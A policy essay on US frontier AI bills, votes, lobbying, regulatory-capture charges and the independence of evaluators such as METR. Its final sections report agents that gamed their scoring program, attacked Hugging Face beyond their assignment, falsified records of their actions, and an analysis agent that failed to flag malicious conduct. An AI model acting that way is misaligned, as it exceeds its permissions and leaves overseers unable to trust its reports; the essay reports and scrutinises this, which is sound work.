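The bill's main practical weakness is its definitions. Nobody can be sure before training a model that it will exceed human abilities, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar would also ban models that show warning signs. But some of those signs have already appeared. Existing models have deceived people in tests, and in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models would help people make dangerous weapons. Read literally, the bill might ban products that millions of people use. The new department could solve this by setting a minimum level for each ability, but then its officials, who have not yet been appointed, would decide much of what the law means.

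Some opponents, including people in the technology industry, reject a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would require the United States to seek such an agreement and use export controls in the meantime. This only partly answers the objection, because the pause would begin at once and China might never sign. A better reply is that no country benefits from being first to build a machine it cannot control. That should convince people who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but those who expect it to obey its makers will still worry about who builds it.

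Casar also answers the objection that a pause would delay medical discoveries. He says the bill would leave many AI systems alone and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A hospital could presumably keep using a program that reads X-rays, but research that needed a more capable general model would have to wait.

Casar says the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He and Sanders also argue that the companies have already accepted the principle of stopping development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development that outran their safeguards. The bill would write similar commitments into law, though the companies had meant to decide for themselves when to stop.

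Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the ban's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, is planning a second bill that is closer to that approach. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place.

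Supporters of a ban have a serious objection to the FRONTIER Act. A lab could pass every audit and report every incident on time while building a system that nobody could control. The Commerce Secretary could stop it with an emergency order, but only after recognising the danger, which might never happen under an administration that doubts the danger exists.

### What voters said

In an exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. These results do not show exactly which policy voters wanted.

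The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would have counted towards the 56 percent even if she had never heard of Amodei. The ballot measures have the same problem, since a town can reject a data centre because of its noise without having any opinion on recursive self-improvement.

Other surveys address safety more directly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, which is consistent with the large majority for stricter guardrails in Quinnipiac's poll. These results support Trahan's position at least as well as Sanders's.

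The Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban, commissioned a poll in autumn 2025. Of those polled, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would. Respondents did not have to weigh a ban against losing a lead over China, which is the choice Trump offers.

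### The votes in the new Congress

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and Republicans won 173, a count that leaves out three seats. Democrats also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents can usually keep debating a bill until 60 senators vote to stop them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

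| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three remaining seats, they would need 28 Republican votes in the House instead of 31. The table also assumes that no Democrat votes against the bill, which is optimistic even for audits and very optimistic for a ban.

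A modest bill looks able to win the four Republican senators it would need to overcome a filibuster. Hawley has already sponsored compulsory testing, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Overriding a veto would require eleven Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to defy their own party's President, so a frontier AI law probably needs Trump to sign it or let it take effect without his signature.

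Trahan could therefore lose votes whichever way she decides on preemption. If she lets states keep stricter laws, she pleases Democrats, most of whom already support her, but may lose Obernolte and the Republicans she needs. Trump also wants federal law to override state laws. If she keeps the July clause, Democrats from states with their own AI laws may object. She could lose about 40 of them in the House and still pass the bill, but she would have to replace any she lost in the Senate with another Republican. A compromise might override state laws for a few years, as the June draft did, to give Congress time to show that the federal system works.

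Congress can also attach a provision to a bill the President badly wants, such as the annual defence authorisation act. Trump vetoed that act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and both chambers overrode the veto within days. But Republicans were then defending the whole military budget, and they might not override a veto to protect AI audits.

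### The last weeks of the old Congress

The outgoing Congress has done more about chips and data centres than about frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act to its amendment stage. The bill includes protections against data centres raising household electricity costs, an easier cause to support than licensing AI assessors.

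Anger over how the administration had policed Nvidia's sales to China also prompted members of both parties to seek tougher chip controls in the defence authorisation act. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from renting them remotely. Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, supported adding chip restrictions. If Congress passed them, Trump would find it harder to argue that any American safety rule would let China win the AI race.

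More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, lead it with Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. They intend to help write bills and to find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus cannot pass laws or issue subpoenas, but its members could vote as a bipartisan bloc in the next Congress.

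Democrats have not settled who will take charge of AI in January. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee. Semafor later reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

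### Investigations

The new Democratic majorities can investigate the labs without Trump's support or 60 Senate votes. After the Hugging Face attack, Mark Warner had to rely on voluntary conversations with OpenAI employees, according to his statement quoted in an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night about how much paper this would take.

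Democrats and outside groups have said they want to examine the administration's decisions on chip exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They could ask OpenAI why it failed to notice its agents' attack, or ask Anthropic for the evidence it removed from METR's October assessment. The companies would probably object that the material contains trade secrets. Committees often settle such disputes by reading documents in private, which would let at least a few elected officials see evidence the public has not.

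## Who would gain from the proposed rules

Anyone can check the charge of regulatory capture against the bills and the companies' public filings. If the charge is right, the rules the labs want should cost newcomers more than they cost the labs, and the labs should support only rules of that kind. Exemptions for small companies would be evidence against the charge, and so would large companies' opposition to the rules. Neither is conclusive alone, because a lab can support a rule with a generous exemption if the rule also costs the lab almost nothing, and it may oppose a rule only to avoid paperwork.

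### Whom the thresholds catch

Legislators have tried to identify the most dangerous developers by how much computation they use, how much a training run costs and how much money they earn. The first two tests cover nearly the same companies. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take one chip about 70 million hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

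A start-up with $10 million therefore can't cross the threshold by accident. Some serious competitors have also stayed well below it. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for its January 2025 release, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

| Rule | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train |
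| California's SB 53, law since 2025 | Developers that pass 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers that pass 10^26 operations, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessor | Developers that pass 10^26 operations, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months |

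Obernolte and Trahan aimed their June draft mainly at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required large developers to have a licensed organisation audit and assess them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their July bill kept the licensed assessor only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and required a simpler yearly audit for those with $50 million or more.

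The revenue and spending tests count affiliates. Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, so xAI's own modest sales would not keep it out of the top tier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would almost certainly be in that tier too. The strictest part of the bill would apply to the companies that Sacks accuses of wanting it and to few others.

### What an audit might cost

Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. That figure is invented, since frontier AI audits have no established price. (Anthropic's expected $1 billion investment alongside Accenture says little about the price of one audit.)

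| Invented example | Yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $65 billion | About 0.008 percent |
| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | 1 percent |
| Developer just above the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue line | $50 million | 10 percent |
| Exempt start-up | Any | Nothing |

As a share of revenue, the audit costs the mid-sized developer about 130 times more than the leading lab. This pattern would be expected if the charge of regulatory capture were true, and it also appears in ordinary company audits. After Congress tightened the rules on corporate accounts in 2002, the Government Accountability Office found that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the law's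 most expensive requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would require the $50 million developer, which looks worst off, to hire an auditor only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. The hypothetical audit would add 1.5 percent to that annual spending. If the bill's duties cost ten times as much as the audit, they would add 15 percent. That would hurt the developer but probably wouldn't decide who gets to build a frontier model, which already depends mostly on who can afford the chips.

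### What the example leaves out

Revenue is a poor measure of what a newcomer with rich investors can build. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Until it had customers, such a company could train an enormous model without owing an audit under the FRONTIER Act. It would have only the lightest duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. This would help newcomers, but a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it.

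The rules might also cover very small companies. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the count of operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification". A five-person company that downloads a large open-weight model and retrains part of it might therefore count as a frontier developer, with the duties of the lowest tier. Officials would have 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification, and careless criteria would burden the small companies that the bill is meant to leave alone.

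A duty to withdraw released models may affect open-weight developers more than the cost of audits would. Erickson's column in Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to Anthropic's plans, with open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The column puts Meta's profit last year at over $60 billion, so Meta could easily afford an audit, but having to withdraw a released model would be a problem for it regardless of its wealth.

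A threshold can also start to cover poorer companies without anyone voting to lower it. If the price of computation halves, the $140 million training run costs $70 million, and poorer companies can afford to pass a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that 45 to 148 models would have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, but that protects newcomers only if officials use their power to raise them. A large lab that wanted to burden its smaller rivals could lobby to keep the thresholds unchanged.

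The American Conservative warns against relying on exemptions, citing an example from the Great Depression. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees. His ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, which approved industry codes covering wages, hours and trade practices. The exemption did not last, and the Supreme Court case that ended the codes in 1935 involved a family poultry business in Brooklyn.

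The magazine's comparison is strongest as a criticism of agreements among competitors. Nobody is proposing that AI labs fix prices, and safety audits would not amount to a price code, however many were required. But Swope's proposal exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees and the rules that followed did not, which shows that a proposal's exemptions can be dropped when the rules are written.

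### Which bills the companies supported

Large companies have mostly fought binding rules on frontier models. The table lists their positions on the main proposals and includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the leading investor.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Ten-year freeze on state AI rules, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Had asked the White House for relief from state rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Wants regulation only at the federal level |
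| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Supported | Wants a binding federal law, and has backed state laws |
| Google | Opposed | Lobbied for it | No prominent public position | Signed the voluntary accord |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Called it a positive step after it became law | Drafted the voluntary accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Supported | Criticised it as a threat to start-ups | Its founders fund candidates who want one light national framework |

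The entries for Google and Meta on the freeze are based on a Financial Times report about their lobbyists. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin also describes the freeze as heavily backed by Big Tech.

SB 1047 is the hardest case for the charge of regulatory capture, because companies took nearly the reverse of the positions Stigler's theory would predict. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so established labs could afford to comply and start-ups training cheaper models would be exempt. Yet Google and Meta opposed it, as did OpenAI, a year after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Musk supported it, although xAI was then about a year old and far behind them. He had warned about AI for years, so he may not have been thinking about xAI's interests.

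Critics of the labs can fairly reply that OpenAI's reversal fits a different kind of capture. A company might ask for regulation in general, which makes it look responsible, and then oppose each bill that would bind it. OpenAI said it objected to regulation by a state, and it has consistently preferred federal rules since then, but this defence is weaker because Congress has not passed any.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 also weakens Sacks's argument, because the law spares smaller developers from its main duties. But Anthropic had already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires, so it gave up little by supporting the law. The law still put some burden on rivals that had disclosed less, all of which were large.

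The LessWrong essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes another possibility, that industry interests complain about regulatory capture in order to avoid regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's defence of start-ups invites that suspicion, because the bills it attacked mostly exempted start-ups. The firm could answer that its start-ups build on large models and would suffer if developers stopped releasing them openly. That worry is reasonable for SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for some harms from their models, but much less convincing for SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

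### Lobbying and election money

Federal law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a subject does not show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision. The spending figures also cover many subjects besides AI safety, especially at Meta and Google, which lobby on privacy, children and taxes.

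| Spender | Federal lobbying | Election and advocacy money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $13 million, January to June 2026 | $65 million announced for its own groups in state races |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $9.4 million, January to June 2026 | An ordinary corporate committee that gives to both parties |
| Anthropic | About $5.6 million, January to September 2026 | About $40 million to Public First Action, which wants stricter rules |
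| OpenAI | About $3.8 million, January to September 2026 | $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife to Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.4 million, January to June 2025 | $100 million tied to the firm, for Leading the Future |

The lobbying totals combine quarterly figures from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). The autumn figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

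Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. The increase doesn't show that the company wants rules that keep out competitors, because it has many other reasons to lobby, including export controls on its own models. According to Infobae, OpenAI disclosed that it had discussed antitrust protection for sharing information among competitors, which bears directly on the cartel charge.

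The election money went to two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. In the Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports Meta's plans, and *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports the money from the Brockmans and the venture capital firm. Half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

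Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending its donation on elections, and that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own to the allied super PAC. The restriction may matter less than it sounds, because a group that can pay its rent and policy staff with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was therefore wrong about the super PACs when he complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. He is closer to the truth if money raised for future campaigns also counts, because Leading the Future had raised far more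 than it spent.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent $8 million to beat him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. Overall, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. It also spent $4.1 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though the state is heavily Republican.

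These donors' spending also shows what they wanted most. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his primary in spring 2026. The group praised his "pro-growth" record on technology. Its support is weak evidence that the industry wanted his audits, because it came before he introduced the FRONTIER Act and he was also a leading advocate of the national standard the group was advertising for.

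### What researchers have found

Social scientists now use "regulatory capture" more broadly than Stigler did. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, applies the term only when industry influence results in a policy that goes against the public interest. This definition covers weak laws as well as strict ones that keep out rivals, but it excludes heavy lobbying that doesn't lead to such a policy.

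Researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024. Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, rather than burdensome rules that protected the big labs. Some cited the European Union, where companies had pushed for a higher compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Experts said in 15 of the interviews that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

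The study is small, and the researchers found people through lists, searches and personal referrals. They sought a range of political views but left out anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They also showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and more than two years before Amodei's proposal, so they don't show whether his plan would amount to capture. But the experts interviewed mostly feared the opposite of what Sacks fears.

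In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by supplying so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals or requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and then compared the commenters.

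Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. However, the study does not cover private meetings or campaign donations, and a company's unsourced claim about its own model could still sway an official who cannot check it. The researchers also did not measure whether the comments changed the final rules.

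Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, see the companies' influence over AI regulation as a threat to the rule of law. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It is more concerned with capture of an AI regulator by others, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens. For example, a medical association could press the regulator to call a diagnostic model unsafe when its main objection was that the model cost less than a doctor.

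### Two kinds of airline regulation

The airlines are the standard example of capture, but also a useful counterexample. A company that wanted to fly passengers between states had to persuade the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue against it. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none.

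Passengers paid for this protection through higher fares. The Board had no control over flights within a single state, so Pacific Southwest Airlines could fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco without the Board's approval. In the mid-1970s that flight cost less than half as much as a flight of similar length between Boston and Washington, which the Board regulated.

When Congress ended the Board's control over entry, it left safety regulation in place. New airlines still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that their planes, pilots and maintenance were safe. Several did so within a few years, including Midway, New York Air and People Express. Meanwhile Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am, which the old system had protected, all went out of business. Safety certification cost money, but it did not save established airlines from newcomers. (Many of the newcomers later failed too,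 and mergers have since left four airlines with most of the American market.)

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the country needed another airline, so existing airlines could argue that it didn't. The Federal Aviation Administration judged whether the airline was safe to fly. An AI law modelled on the second approach would be less likely to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from new competitors. But engineers know fairly well what makes an aircraft safe, and nobody has a similar standard for a frontier model. An official with a vague safety standard could use it to keep out newcomers almost as easily as the Board did.

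### The proposals most and least open to the charge

Of the proposed rules, an agreement among leading labs to limit their pace, with a waiver from antitrust law, is the most open to the objection that it would benefit the labs themselves, though much depends on which companies it would cover. If the limit applied only to the leading labs, their competitors could catch up. If it applied to every company, it would preserve the current ranking, which would give the leaders good commercial reasons to support it.

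Requiring approval before release could also favor established companies, especially if the agency has wide discretion. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had this problem, and so does the federal department that Sanders and Casar want, although protecting OpenAI is clearly not Sanders's aim. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would also have room for subjective judgement, but only over companies in the top tier, so an assessor could not be used against a newcomer until it earned $5 billion.

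Critics could also object that overriding state law gives industry weaker rules. Two hundred and three state legislators warned in June that companies would "weaponize" a freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Supporters say that start-ups can't afford to follow fifty sets of rules, and for many laws that is true. But Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the targets of the FRONTIER Act's state-law clause. Those laws already put their main duties on large developers, so overriding them would mostly relieve the big labs. Whether that matters depends on whether the federal duties replacing them are at least as strong.

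Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies least to incident reports, published safety frameworks and yearly audits, provided that Congress keeps the thresholds high and makes officials raise them as computation gets cheaper. Smaller companies would find these duties harder to afford than large labs would, but hardly any would be subject to them. The same would be true of compulsory embedded evaluators if Congress applied the same thresholds. Amodei says he wants to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, so his support for a bill that covered them would be good evidence for Sacks's charge.

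## Whether the evaluators are independent

A safety rule that burdens only the largest labs does little good if friends of those labs do the checking. David Sacks made that charge in his September post, where he called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Sacks could still be partly right, because independence can mean at least four things:

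- Money: who pays the evaluator, and whether the payer can stop.
- Personnel: whether the evaluators used to work at the lab, hope to work there or have close friends there.
- Access: whether they can look where they like, or only at what the lab hands over.
- Publication: whether they can tell the public what they found without the lab's consent.

| Evaluator | Money | Personnel | Access | Publication |
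|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus free use of the labs' models | Some former lab employees, and social ties to current ones | Close to an employee's at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI in August | Its own reports, after redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Colleagues who sell services built on Claude | Depends on the contract | No agreed standard when the deal began |
| Irregular | The labs | Security researchers | Models the labs supply | Largely through the labs' own reports |
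| Federal testing centre | Congress | Government staff, under leaders the White House can remove | Models the labs supply voluntarily | Halted in June |

### METR's donors

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team and still runs METR. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

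The donors that METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, or made at their direction, a rule it repeats in *Why donate?*

That rule used to be looser. In an undated fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". By tightening the rule, METR gave up money from people who care about its work and can easily afford to give.

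The American Conservative claims that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, pays for part of METR's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The funding claim is harder to confirm than the family tie. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, when METR's team was still part of it. METR's current donor list doesn't include the grant-maker under either name, but it does include "many others" and some pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out a gift.

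Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, proposed a longer chain of funding between Anthropic and METR in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic, and Bass says his shares help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. It cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation.

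Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares did not literally go to his organisation. These are decent answers to a charge of personal enrichment, but a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises, so it has some interest in good news about the company. That interest could distort METR's findings only if METR needed the foundation's money badly enough to risk its own reputation, which the chain of ownership Bass describes does not establish.

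METR's donor list is better support for Sacks than Bass's theory is. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in that round. Tallinn supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs, and METR thanks that fund for its recommendations. Schmidt and his wife founded Schmidt Sciences. So some of Anthropic's early investors also seem to have helped fund METR.

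This overlap could have arisen without a conspiracy, because the few rich people who took AI catastrophe seriously in 2021 tended to support both a lab that promised to be careful and the researchers who wanted to check on labs. An accountant in METR's position would still have to ask whether those donors own shares today. METR's list gives donors' names without amounts. If METR published the sizes of the largest gifts it received and asked those donors about their holdings, outsiders could judge how much the overlap matters.

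### Friends and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

Gyges argues that METR is not an independent evaluator. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a standard that strict. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

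METR has difficulty finding independent evaluators because most people who understand how labs train models learned it at a lab. Banning former lab employees would make the evaluators more independent but much easier to fool. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in the reports they affect. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make evaluators more willing to publish findings that would embarrass their friends at a lab.

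Evaluators' future jobs may threaten their independence more than their past ones. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with the labs for staff, and the labs pay extremely well. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to avoid displeasing it. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting. If an auditor leaves to become a company's finance chief, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year. METR wouldn't need a new law to ask its embedded staff to accept a similar waiting period, though it would probably lose some recruits.

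### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of evaluators' independence, because OpenAI had good reason to want a lenient account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

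METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR has $71 million and could have paid for the computing itself, but only OpenAI had the records of what the agents did, and METR couldn't have bought them.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps in that material, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine researchers. That access is generous by the industry's standards, and METR got much of it by saying openly that the first batch wasn't enough.

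#### What METR found

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked so that they could fool it. A flaw in the test had made many of their tasks impossible.

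Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their assignment and joined in anyway. Some also practised falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found such fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all were small and easy to spot.

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. METR added an outside account of how the agents reasoned, including their efforts to tamper with the evidence. A company trying to reassure customers could easily have left out those details and called the episode a software fault.

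One finding in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, was more comforting for OpenAI. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. The report is more believable because it includes findings both favorable and unfavorable to OpenAI.

#### What METR could not check

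OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, although nearly all the material it saw dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the use of unauthorised message boards by OpenAI's agents during training from May, or their continued compromise of the company's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has reported.

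The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the attack, such as which models took part and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned repairs would help, or how training had produced this behaviour. A regulator would probably ask about those three things first, because the answers would show whether the same thing could happen again.

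The investigators also couldn't question the main model. OpenAI told them it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves either, though they could ask for more data and often got it. They estimated that their records covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. They saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they relied partly on OpenAI's word that the records were complete and unaltered.

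Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Most of this work used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. In one case, quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that this failure was deliberate.

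A lab might one day have to investigate models that cover for one another. If its investigators relied on one of those models to read the evidence, they could miss the most important part. Using another company's model would reduce that risk, but the lab would have to send its transcripts outside the company or run a competitor's model on its own systems.

#### The wish to be invited back

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report. METR could describe important redactions if the two agreed on the wording, and it states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others.

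OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says it knew that a harsh process might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It admits that this concern affected its "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

That footnote matters more than anything in the donor list. OpenAI paid METR nothing but could still influence the report, because METR wanted labs to give it access in the future. METR would have worried about losing that access even if its donors had sold all their Anthropic shares.

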